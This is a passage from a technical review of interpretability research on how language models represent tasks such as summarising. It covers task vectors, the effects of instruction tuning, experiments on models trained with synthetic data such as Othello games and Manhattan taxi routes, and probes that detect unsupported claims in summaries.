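Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how the state affects the answer. They used a different method from patching, which assumes that components contribute separately, because superadditivity calls that assumption into question. For any one input, a linear operation can replace each nonlinear operation in a transformer without changing the result. The model's calculation then becomes a sum of paths, each running from an input token to the output. There are too many paths to examine them all, so the team followed each head only to the tokens it attended to most. They kept the paths that would, on their own, put the right answer among the model's top 100 words.

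More of these paths usually started at the end of the instruction than at any other token. The exception was the instruction about flying, where most paths started at the end of the first sentence. That sentence was already a complete instruction, and a second sentence asked for "yes" or "no". Different tasks activated much the same heads in the early layers but different heads in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a common process forms the state, which then selects a circuit, a set of components that work together on the task.

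They also conclude that base models form the state but need instruction tuning before it can select a circuit. The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Because of memory limits, the path analysis covered only the models with 1 billion parameters. It also involved no interventions, so the task might have activated different heads without the state selecting them. Patching the state into base models also improved their answers, which means their later layers were already using it to some extent.

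Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors generally worked much better in tuned models than in base models. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors improved after supervised training on requests and responses and again after preference training, but hardly at all after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The team also added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three of the five base models, accuracy rose almost to the level the vectors achieved in the tuned versions. In the other two, both from the Llama 3.2 family, the vectors had little effect or made the model slightly worse.

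The two studies are compatible if they measured different stages of one process. A model may form a state at the end of the instruction, and attention heads may then carry information about the task to the point where the answer begins. Function vectors capture the information that arrives there. If a base model formed the state but passed on little of it, a probe could easily identify the task even though the model's instruction vectors were weak. And if the base model's later layers could already do the task, a vector from the tuned model would be enough to make them do it, as it was in three cases. Tuning would then mainly strengthen the connection between the request and an existing ability, as the selection view predicts. A direct test would be to disable the heads that Davidson and colleagues identified and check whether the state at the end of the instruction still affects the answer.

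### Heads that name the task

Models may share some processing between instructions and demonstrations, despite the small overlap between the heads for each. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output directly into scores for words. For antonyms, some heads gave high scores to "opposite" and "reverse", and for capitals, some heads gave a high score to "cities". In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an average of 73% of these heads appeared with both instructions and demonstrations.

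The criterion was generous, since a head met it if even one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. But the heads also affected the answers. When Yang and colleagues patched the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave no task, the models regained between 10% and 90% of their performance, depending on the task. Outputs taken from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while outputs from a related task did not work.

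These heads may partly explain why wording matters. The Llama model's accuracy at giving antonyms of the same words varied by a factor of four across prompts. Prompts that led to right answers activated the heads more strongly, and strengthening the heads' output corrected some of the failures. In other cases, a second task seemed to compete with the first. Given the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model should have completed "Bluesmobile" with the car's maker, Dodge, but it answered "America". North Korea is both the maker and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile, so the example had activated heads for the wrong task. "Please summarise this" could be ambiguous in a similar way, since a base model may also have learned to associate the phrase with exercise sheets.

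In one test with longer outputs, the team strengthened heads associated with the word "Python" while a model was completing JavaScript programs. The model switched to Python 90% of the time at a moderate strength, but only repeated the word "Python" at a high strength.

Similar heads could exist for "summary", although the team did not look for them. If strengthening those heads made a model summarise an article instead of continuing it, that would be good evidence that they represent which task to perform. It would not show how the model chooses what to include, since separate heads retrieved the answers in the experiments on facts.

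### Base models that have already seen instructions

These comparisons are only partly informative about next-token training on ordinary text, because OLMo-2's base models were also trained on many instructions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes two stages of training, first mostly on web pages and then on a smaller selection of higher-quality text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 16.6% of each 50-billion-token sample in the second stage, or about 8 billion tokens, came from FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. The 1-billion-parameter model went through a similar second stage.

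*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes the original version of FLAN, a collection of 62 existing datasets covering twelve types of task, with ten instruction templates written for each dataset. It was intended for instruction tuning, but OLMo-2's base model training included the same kind of material, so a base model that forms distinct states for different instructions may have learned to do so from FLAN.

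The developers released thousands of training checkpoints, so researchers could repeat Bigoulaeva and colleagues' experiments on one from before the second stage. If that checkpoint already had the task states, ordinary text would be a much more likely source. The next generation's second stage also included instruction data, which made up about 6% of its 100 billion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

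### How little training is enough

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took more care over this problem in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They used two base models, each with 7 billion parameters. One was an earlier OLMo, from February 2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. The other was Llama 2, for which the researchers had no such assurance.

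In the main experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,030 good responses but left out the requests. The models could learn what a helpful response looks like, but not which response goes with which request. They also trained models on narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title. They then compared each model with a normally tuned version of itself, using another language model to judge which responded better to a range of requests. A model as good as the tuned version would win 50% of the time.

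| Further training | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained only on responses must have learned how to match responses to requests during their original training. Even the model trained on poems usually gave an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. The exceptions were the models trained on chess, which responded to almost everything with a list of moves.

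Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether base models give the right response to a request a higher probability than a good response to a different request. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% afterwards. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can therefore give the right response a higher probability than a wrong one and still produce neither, because something else, such as another request, is more probable than both.

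But a model can pass this test using surface patterns. A recipe for tiramisu contains the word "tiramisu", so a model that gives repeated words a higher probability will rank it above a biography. The equivalent test for summarising would pair an article with its own summary and a summary of another article, and shared names would usually be enough to identify the right one. A harder version would compare two summaries of the same article, one of which leaves out the main event.

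The team also made Llama 2 follow instructions without further training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three hand-written rules. The rules made it more likely to stop as its response got longer, discouraged it from repeating words, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words and symbols. The adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, about ten times as many as the base model. None of the rules contains information about how to answer a request, so that ability must have come from the base model.

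Other work suggests that tuning mainly affects style. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared models' word probabilities before and after tuning and found that most of the changes involved stylistic words such as transitions. Hewitt and colleagues add that the base model would have made the same choice for 77.7% of tokens, but they caution that the remaining choices could still be hard to get right. For example, a weak chess program may lose to a strong one because of the 5% of moves on which they differ.

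Tuning can also change how a model processes its input. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, asked 15 models to classify nouns as living or nonliving, and repeated each noun after a varying number of others. Repetition made all seven base models more confident in the right answer, regardless of the gap. In most of the tuned models, the benefit faded as the gap grew, and in the largest Qwen model tested (14 billion parameters), repetition eventually made performance worse. Disabling heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word sharply reduced the effect of repetition, but only in base models. A tuned model might therefore rely less on repeated names when it summarises, though classifying single nouns is very different from summarising an article.

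### What a base model writes after "please summarise this"

A base model given an article followed by "please summarise this" might write a summary, another exercise or a forum user's reply. Newer base models can still treat a request as GPT-3 treated the one about the moon landing. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a Mistral base model that continues the user's instruction as though it were part of a document, while the tuned version answers it. For this reason, researchers often give a base model demonstrations of the task they want it to do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used three.

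A base model that writes a summary may keep going afterwards. GPT-3 followed its summary of the handbag article with a comprehension question. When Hewitt and colleagues removed the rule that made their model more likely to stop, its win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%, a larger drop than from removing either of their other two rules. Someone who judges a base model by its whole output may therefore underrate the summary it begins with.

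A recent base model that responds to "please summarise this" with a good summary may have learned to do so from thousands of similar requests that its developers supplied. "TL;DR:" is a better cue for testing what ordinary text teaches, because people were writing summaries after it long before developers trained models on instructions.

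## Tests on models trained where the true rule is known

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly which requests and summaries most large language models saw in training, and nobody can calculate the best possible prediction after "TL;DR:". Researchers can avoid both problems by training a small model from scratch on artificial data. They choose the rule that generates the data, so they can work out what a perfect learner would predict and check whether a model learns to make the same predictions from next-token training. Most of these experiments use numbers, dice rolls, game moves or street directions, and none of the models had to summarise.

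### Memorised tasks and general methods

A model that writes good summaries might have learned either a list of familiar kinds of summary or a method that works for any kind. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple version of this question. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input x (also eight numbers) and an output y, which is w·x plus random noise. The model has to predict y for the next x. The researchers trained each transformer on a fixed collection of tasks, with new inputs every time, then tested it on tasks from outside the collection.

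They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the training tasks. It averages them, giving each task i a weight proportional to

exp(−(squared errors of task i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the mixture formula again, with the examples serving as the cue. The general predictor allows for every possible w and uses ridge regression, a standard way of fitting noisy data:

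w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs of the examples and y their outputs.

An example with a single weight, w, shows how the memorising predictor and ridge regression differ. Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. The prompt contains y = 1.8 for x = 1 and y = 3.6 for x = 2, which fit a new task, w = 1.8. The memorising predictor gives w = 1 about 3,000 times the weight of w = 3, so for x = 3 it predicts 3.0. Ridge regression estimates w as 1.71 and predicts 5.1, much closer to the correct answer of 5.4.

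Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, extra training on the same tasks made the model memorise more, while above it the extra training made the model's predictions more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

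Next-token training can therefore produce a general method from a limited set of tasks. But this result doesn't fit the argument that a model learns the general method because doing so minimises the loss. Above the threshold, the transformers solved new tasks, but their training loss stayed higher than it would have been if they had memorised the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so nobody can check which side of such a threshold a language model is on. Summarising might count as one task, or writing headlines, abstracts, minutes and plot summaries might each count as a separate task. A request to "keep only what the losing side would regret" would then be like a new w.

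### States that match the evidence

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined the activations of small transformers trained on three kinds of data: rolls of biased dice, regression problems, and Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Raventós and colleagues did not examine activations in their experiments on prediction.

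Suppose there are three dice, which roll a six with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone picks one at random and rolls two sixes with it. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities that they picked each die are now 83%, 13% and 3%. A perfect predictor of the next roll would use these as weights to average the three dice's chances of rolling a six.

Yan and colleagues defined each task's vector as the model's average activation on long sequences from that task, minus its average over all tasks. With three training tasks, activations in the middle layers were close to

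overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a vector for the current token

where the θs are the task vectors and the βs are weights that add up to 1. The weights closely followed the correct Bayesian probabilities as the sequence grew longer. This is much stronger evidence than good predictions alone.

The weights also affected the output. When the team replaced them with random weights, the model's predictions moved towards the mixture that the new weights implied. For Markov chains, the divergence from that mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20 when the team shuffled which vector stood for which task.

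The model used other directions in its activations for tasks it had never seen. In a further experiment, three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences and a varying number of rare tasks supplied the rest. As the number of rare tasks grew, the models learned to handle new tasks, and their activations on those tasks were nearly at right angles to the common task vectors. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the models lost when the team removed each set of directions. Figures above 100% mean that the model did worse than it had with no context.

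| Data | Task vectors removed, common tasks | Task vectors removed, new tasks | Other directions removed, common tasks | Other directions removed, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

If language models work the same way, a vector taken from "TL;DR:" prompts might have no effect on an unusual request for a summary, even though the model had a state for that request elsewhere. Yan and colleagues found a similar arrangement in pretrained language models doing one-word tasks, but did not test whether those models used it.

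The arrangement did not hold for one kind of data. The team hid a string of 20 matched brackets among random tokens. Where the next bracket depended on one much earlier, the string's identity and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. The model had recorded the whole sequence of brackets so far, and no shorter description captured it. A summary also depends on material far back in the text, so a compact state might represent the request to summarise while information about what to include stays spread over many positions in the article.

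### Swapping the state

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces how two-layer transformers predict Markov chains with ten states. Models trained on few chains memorised them. Their first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states in the sequence, and their second averaged these codes into a task vector that identified the chain. The final block combined this vector with the current state to look up which state usually comes next.

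To test this account, the team ran a model on a sequence from one chain and patched in the task vector from another chain. The model then followed the other chain's rule. For example, if state 4 usually leads to 7 in the first chain and to 2 in the second, the patched model would predict 2 after a 4.

Models trained on many chains used a different method, which also worked on new chains. They averaged what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, a process with no task vector to swap.

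Here, the models with a clean task vector had memorised their rules, while the models with a general method had no such vector, so patching may not reveal a task model. A task vector does not always indicate memorisation, since Gibson and colleagues showed that a simplified network could use one to generalise if the vector was large enough and the training data varied enough. But a successful patch does not by itself show whether the model has learned a general rule. For example, in the Port Ellis experiment, which involves a ferry running aground and a fire, a patch at "TL;DR:" might change the summary by selecting a memorised template for shipping accidents.

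Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94, the models memorised without first learning the general method. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they learned the general method first, then switched to memorising as training continued. Above 7,000, they seemed to keep the general method. The lower threshold depended on which method the model learned faster. When the team slowed learning of the general method, this threshold roughly doubled. They attribute the upper threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

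Yan and colleagues think data matters more than storage. In their experiments, a wider network only delayed the change to a general method, while keeping the amount of data per rare task constant prevented it over the range they could test. The two papers measured different transitions, so both explanations could be right. If language models also lose general methods during training, an early checkpoint might handle unusual requests for summaries better than the finished model, at least relative to its performance on ordinary requests.

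### When task states appear in training

Han et al. trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs, of which only four affected the output. There were four possible sets of relevant inputs, and the model had to infer from the examples which set applied.

At first, its activations were much the same for all four sets, and it treated every problem as if all 16 inputs might matter. Then the activations for one set separated from the rest, and the loss on that set fell sharply as the model began to use only the four relevant inputs. The other three sets separated later, again as their losses fell, so the model was learning to tell the tasks apart at the same time as it learned to do them differently. Patching gave matching results. Swapping activations among three sets made little difference while they still shared a state, but once all four had separated, any swap between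 sets raised the loss.

Models do not always form a separate state for each task. When the tasks' sets of relevant inputs overlapped, their states remained partly merged even at the end of training. In another experiment, the model solved three types of regression with largely the same attention heads, and the states for the three types overlapped heavily. A model might likewise have no distinct state for summarising if it uses the same mechanism to write headlines and conclusions. The prompt's format can also affect whether a task state forms. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on regression formed a task state with one prompt format, but finds no evidence of one with another.

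Han et al. also examined checkpoints of the 2024 OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data. The tasks were to find the first word of a given type, such as a noun, and to perform logical operations on binary numbers. As training went on, the states for different tasks became easier to tell apart and accuracy rose, though more gradually than in the small model. This is good evidence that training on ordinary text can produce task states without a collection of instructions, at least for short tasks with demonstrations.

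However, a model could still perform poorly when its activations clearly identified the task. Han et al. measured how often they could identify the task from the most similar activations. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they could do so 68% of the time on the word-type tasks, and the model's accuracy was 25.5%. A more informative prompt raised identification to 97%, but accuracy only to 34.4%. Further training of the first ten layers raised identification to 95% and accuracy to 69.4%.

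### Othello and the map of Manhattan

The tests so far concern which task a model is doing. A summary must also be true to the events in its source, so the model needs some record of what happened. Board games offer a controlled way to study such records, because each sequence of moves leads to exactly one position.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from transcripts alone, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its activations represented the board position. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes could read the board from the activations, even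 though the transcripts record only where players put discs, not which discs are flipped.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual tests were too easy. They imagined a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, but it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

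Their own tests use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, after which a model should allow the same continuations. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after the first sequence but not the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model allows after only the first sequence that are in fact legal only from the first state. The Connect-4 program has a recall of zero.

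Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as "East" and "North". The true map has 4,580 intersections. The models' next turn was legal almost every time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the map the team reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models' directions failed when the team introduced detours. Othello models also did much worse on the new tests than on the old ones.

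The group reached a similar conclusion about physics in 2025. Its models, trained on the paths of planets, failed to recover Newton's mechanics, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026).

The detour results are the most relevant to summarising. A model could summarise ordinary news well and still fail on an article that puts its main event in an unusual place, much as the taxi models failed on unusual routes. But the compression and distinction tests are demanding, and their results depend on how small a probability must be before a continuation counts as forbidden. A model with a partial record that is good enough for most purposes can still fail them.

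Drożdż and Heilbron found more encouraging results using short stories in which people move objects between locations. They compared the probabilities that base models gave to correct and incorrect endings about where an object was. Accuracy rose from 53.5% for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 89.6% for one with 12 billion. People choosing between written answers under a time limit scored 79.3%. The larger models still performed well when invented words replaced the objects' names, so they were not just guessing where such objects usually go.

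This is closer to summarising than Othello is, since a summary of a story has to get the ending right. The evidence comes only from the model's outputs, and the stories were made from templates. But it suggests that next-token training on ordinary text can teach a model to keep track of events, even if imperfectly.

### Features that do not help with the next word

In the article about Port Ellis, the word after "killed two people" is probably "and". Recording that the grounding was the most important event would hardly help a model predict that word. Why would next-token training make a model store that information before anyone asks for a summary?

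Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, answer this by dividing up the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the parameters. For the activation at any one position and layer,

total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from predicting the next token using that activation. The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, when attention heads can retrieve the activation. The shared part comes from predictions that do not use the activation. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the model may compute it at others too.

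To test the idea, Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences whose first half was random. Every token in the second half was one of the most frequent tokens in the first. Knowing which token is most frequent so far doesn't help predict the random half, but ordinary models still encoded this information there. The encoding became much weaker when the team blocked the pre-cached part of the gradient and used separate parameters for the two halves.

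They then retrained an Othello model and measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to the model's representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. A positive value means that the part helped to form the representation.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
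| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part gave no clear help with squares that did not affect the next move, and probes read those squares less accurately. The other two parts still gave the model enough signal to learn them. Rofin and colleagues present this as an explanation for the flaws that Vafa and colleagues found, which were worst when two boards had the same legal next moves. Their explanation makes the Othello findings easier to reconcile, since the model represents the board but represents some of it poorly.

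The researchers also trained small language models on children's stories. Blocking the pre-cached gradient raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but had little effect on how well the models represented grammar. It had more effect on how well they represented a passage's position in the story.

Salience is a good candidate for pre-caching because it helps a model predict an article's later paragraphs, its readers' replies and any summary. However, the Othello result suggests that a detail that matters to the summary but seldom affects the next few words may get a weaker representation than one that is useful immediately. Nobody measured salience in these experiments, but researchers could block the pre-cached gradient in a larger model and see whether its summaries miss the main event more often.

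### Information that a model does not use

Even an accurate record doesn't help if the model doesn't use it when writing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by assigning unrelated words to the points of a grid or line. A random walk along the grid might produce "city, lamp, wing, lamp", where each word is next to the previous one on the grid. After enough steps, the model's activations for the words take on the shape of the grid, even though the prompt never describes it.

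The team tested four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it appeared at the start of their own response. They often failed when the same walk appeared in the user's message, where the only difference was that they had to use the information a few tokens later. Their activations represented the grid at least as well in this case.

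In a harder test, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the grid representations were largely inert, their term for representations that a probe can read but that play no part in the model's response. Leading reasoning models from 2025, such as GPT-5, did better with words arranged in a line but also failed on grids.

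In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found a way to get models to use these representations. Before the test, they showed the models complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and correct answer. Each demonstration assigned the words to the grid differently, so the models could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families.

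The demonstrations made the model rely more on its representation of the test grid, which probes could read equally well with or without them. The team removed the information about the grid from the activations and, for comparison, removed the same number of random directions. Removing the grid information did more damage, and the difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. The demonstrations also moved the representation to different directions in the activations, where later layers may be able to read it more easily. Matsutani and colleagues caution that this explains only part of the improvement, since demonstrations also let a model rule out some answers.

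GPT-3's news summaries may have improved with five demonstrations because the demonstrations identified the task, but the grid experiments suggest that demonstrations might also lead a model to use information about the article that it would otherwise compute but not use. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train a probe for salience and compare the effect of removing its direction from the model's activations with and without demonstrations. If the probe worked equally well in both cases but removing the direction harmed the summaries more with demonstrations, then without them the model probably computed salience but didn't use it.

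This problem may be less severe with ordinary articles. In the grid experiments, the prompt gave familiar words new, arbitrary relations that the models had no practice using. A model reading about a ferry and a fire can draw on what it learned about both in training.

### Testing summaries without a single correct answer

The biggest obstacle to applying these methods to summarising is the lack of a known true rule, such as ridge regression or the map of Manhattan, to compare the model with. Physicians disagreed about what matters in a medical trial, so a model whose ranking differs from one physician's is not necessarily wrong. No one can calculate the ideal probability of a summary to compare with the model's, either.

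The compression and distinction tests can still work without agreement on the best summary, because they compare a model's outputs for two articles. Researchers need to agree only on which changes to an article should affect its summary. To test compression, a researcher could report the same events in two articles with different wording and order, and check that the model gives similar probabilities to the same set of summaries. To test distinction, the articles could use nearly the same words but differ in which event matters, as the two versions of the Port Ellis article do. A model that always wrote "Something happened in Port Ellis" would pass the compression test and fail the distinction test.

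A researcher could also generate artificial stories in which an exact rule determines salience. A program might follow each story about several accidents with a report of the one that killed the most people. After training a small model on these stories, the researcher could test it with new kinds of accident, larger numbers and different orders of events. The experiment could show whether next-token training teaches the model the rule or only a shortcut, and how many kinds of story it needs. However, human writers weigh deaths against money, novelty and their readers' interests, and a model that learned to compare death tolls might be no better at weighing all of these.

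## Is the relation between text and summary represented?

Very few researchers have looked inside a language model while it summarises. The published work consists largely of one study of attention in a small GPT-2, a series of detectors for invented statements, and some experiments on controlling a summary's length or topic. The main experiments on whether models plan their responses used other tasks.

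Researchers can test separately whether a model represents which parts of the source are important, whether it represents which claims the source supports, and whether it forms a plan for the whole summary. A model might summarise without such a plan, since it could decide what to include one sentence at a time.

### Attention before and after training on summaries

Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each training example was an article followed by "TL;DR:" and its summary. Mishra measured how widely each attention head spread its attention, using entropy:

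H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. If it gives 85% to one of them and 5% to each of the others, its entropy is 0.59. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of 62% of the heads, which Mishra interprets as a shift towards identifying important content.

However, entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention. A head that always attends to the last comma has very low entropy, but its attention doesn't track importance. One change Mishra describes looks more like a shortcut, since a head in layer 5 began attending to the first sentences of paragraphs. Two heads in layer 2 became 12.5% more active on important content, but Mishra reports no control for position.

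The fine-tuned model was also a poor summariser. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 13.7 to 18.6, whereas three random sentences scored 28.8 on the same dataset in the original GPT-2 experiment. Differences in how the two teams produced and scored the summaries may explain some of the gap, but a model this weak is less likely to represent which parts of a text matter.

Mishra also proposes that layers 2, 3 and 5 form a "summarization circuit", because fine-tuning only those layers, with a method that trains a small number of added parameters, gave a score of 18.2, compared with 14.8 when the same method covered the whole model. But the targeted version used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, and Mishra did not try three other layers for comparison. Mishra also did not disable or patch the circuit to see whether summaries got worse.

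Even a stronger experiment of this kind would reveal little about what a model learns from next-token training on ordinary text, because comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows only what fine-tuning changed. If GPT-2 already had a head that attended to an article's main event, and fine-tuning didn't change it, the head would not appear in the results. The heads that did change may have learned only the length and style of CNN's highlights.

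A more direct test would probe a base model's activations for salience before any cue to summarise appears, controlling for position in the text. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, which gave models shrinking word limits, inferred their priorities only from the summaries they produced.

### Looking back at the source

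Researchers know more about support, because companies want to detect invented statements and have an obvious use for a signal that reveals them. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model is more likely to invent something when it attends to its own recent words instead of the source. At each step of writing, they calculated a lookback ratio for every attention head:

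lookback ratio = A / (A + S)

A is the head's average attention to each token of the article, and S is its average attention to each token of the summary so far. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to an article of 400 tokens and 20% to the 20 summary tokens generated so far. Then A is 0.002, S is 0.01 and the ratio A/(A + S) is 0.17. If the article's share drops to 40%, the ratio falls to 0.03.

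The team had an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters summarise 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked passages in the summaries that the articles didn't support, and found at least one in about half of the summaries. In a check of 70 examples, people agreed with its judgements 97% of the time. The team averaged each of the 1,024 heads' ratios over each passage, and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether the article supported the passage.

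The table compares this classifier with one that uses the model's activations in layer 28. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 50%. All the scores are for summaries, but the classifiers in the last column were trained only on answers to questions about documents.

| Classifier and unit of text | Trained on summaries | Trained on question answering |
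|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, marked passages | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| Activations, marked passages | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Lookback ratios, eight-token windows | 85.3% | 66.1% |
| Activations, eight-token windows | 95.2% | 57.7% |

When the classifiers were given the start and end of each passage, they worked almost as well on summaries after training on a different task as after training on summaries. The signal is therefore not specific to summarising, which is consistent with its reflecting support in general. With fixed windows of eight tokens, which often mix supported and unsupported words, both classifiers did much worse on a task they had not been trained on. The activation classifier's score of 95.2% therefore probably depended a lot on features of its own training set.

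However, a high lookback ratio is questionable evidence that a model represents whether the article supports its summary. A model has to attend to the article to copy from it, but it can invent something without doing so. The ratio could separate copied passages from uncopied ones even if the model doesn't represent support at all. It should also miss the subtler errors that current models make, such as reversing cause and effect, because a model can attend closely to the right sentence and still misinterpret it.

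### A direction for unsupported claims

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tested detectors on these subtler errors. They gave a model an article followed by a sentence about it, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the sentence's final full stop. The model read the sentence but did not write it, so the experiment tests whether a model registers an unsupported claim in text it reads.

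On news summaries, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters detected invented statements with an F1 score of 0.99 for CNN and Daily Mail and 0.97 for XSum, where 1 is the maximum. F1 combines the share of invented statements the probe caught with the share of statements it flagged that were actually invented. A probe on the smallest GPT-2 reached 0.78 on CNN and Daily Mail. This result is the most relevant to next-token training, because GPT-2 is a base model from before developers collected instruction data. But the score is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flags every statement would score 0.67 if half of them were invented.

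The inventions were easy for these probes to detect because they were written on request. The researchers asked a version of GPT-4.1 to write either a faithful continuation or one with a plausible detail that the article did not support. Sentences with such added details may have a recognisable style. They also tend to contain new words, and detectors based on word overlap alone came within about 15 points of the probe. A probe trained on one news dataset worked almost as well on the other, but GPT-4.1 had produced the inventions in both.

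The team therefore made 2,000 short stories whose last sentence either fits or logically contradicts the rest. In one, a bald character goes for a haircut. On these stories the probe's score fell to 0.75, while the word-overlap detector scored 0.66 and Lookback Lens 0.48. The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.84. Larger models may thus carry information about whether a text supports a statement, beyond the words the two share, but the probe detects it much less reliably than the news results suggest.

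### Whether the model uses the signal

Chuang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model uses the signal while writing a summary. They had Llama 2 generate eight candidates for the next eight tokens, used the lookback classifier to pick the best, and repeated this until the summary was finished. On XSum, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The same procedure with the activation classifier did not improve the results.

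So after Llama 2 had written an invented phrase, its attention pattern often contained a sign that the phrase was invented, and the model did not fully use that sign when choosing words in its ordinary way. But because a classifier outside the model made the selection, the experiment doesn't show that Llama 2 uses anything like the lookback ratio when it writes without help.

O'Neill and colleagues report that adding activity along the probe's direction while a model generates text makes unsupported statements more common, and that removing it makes them rarer. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, possibly because the model compares its claims with the source and records the result there. Or the direction might mark an embellished style, like that of a novelist or a careless forum user, and adding it would switch on that style without any comparison. One could try to distinguish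 these explanations by adding the direction just after the model has written a claim that the source supports. If the model then retracts the claim, or calls it unsupported when asked, the direction probably records a judgement about support.

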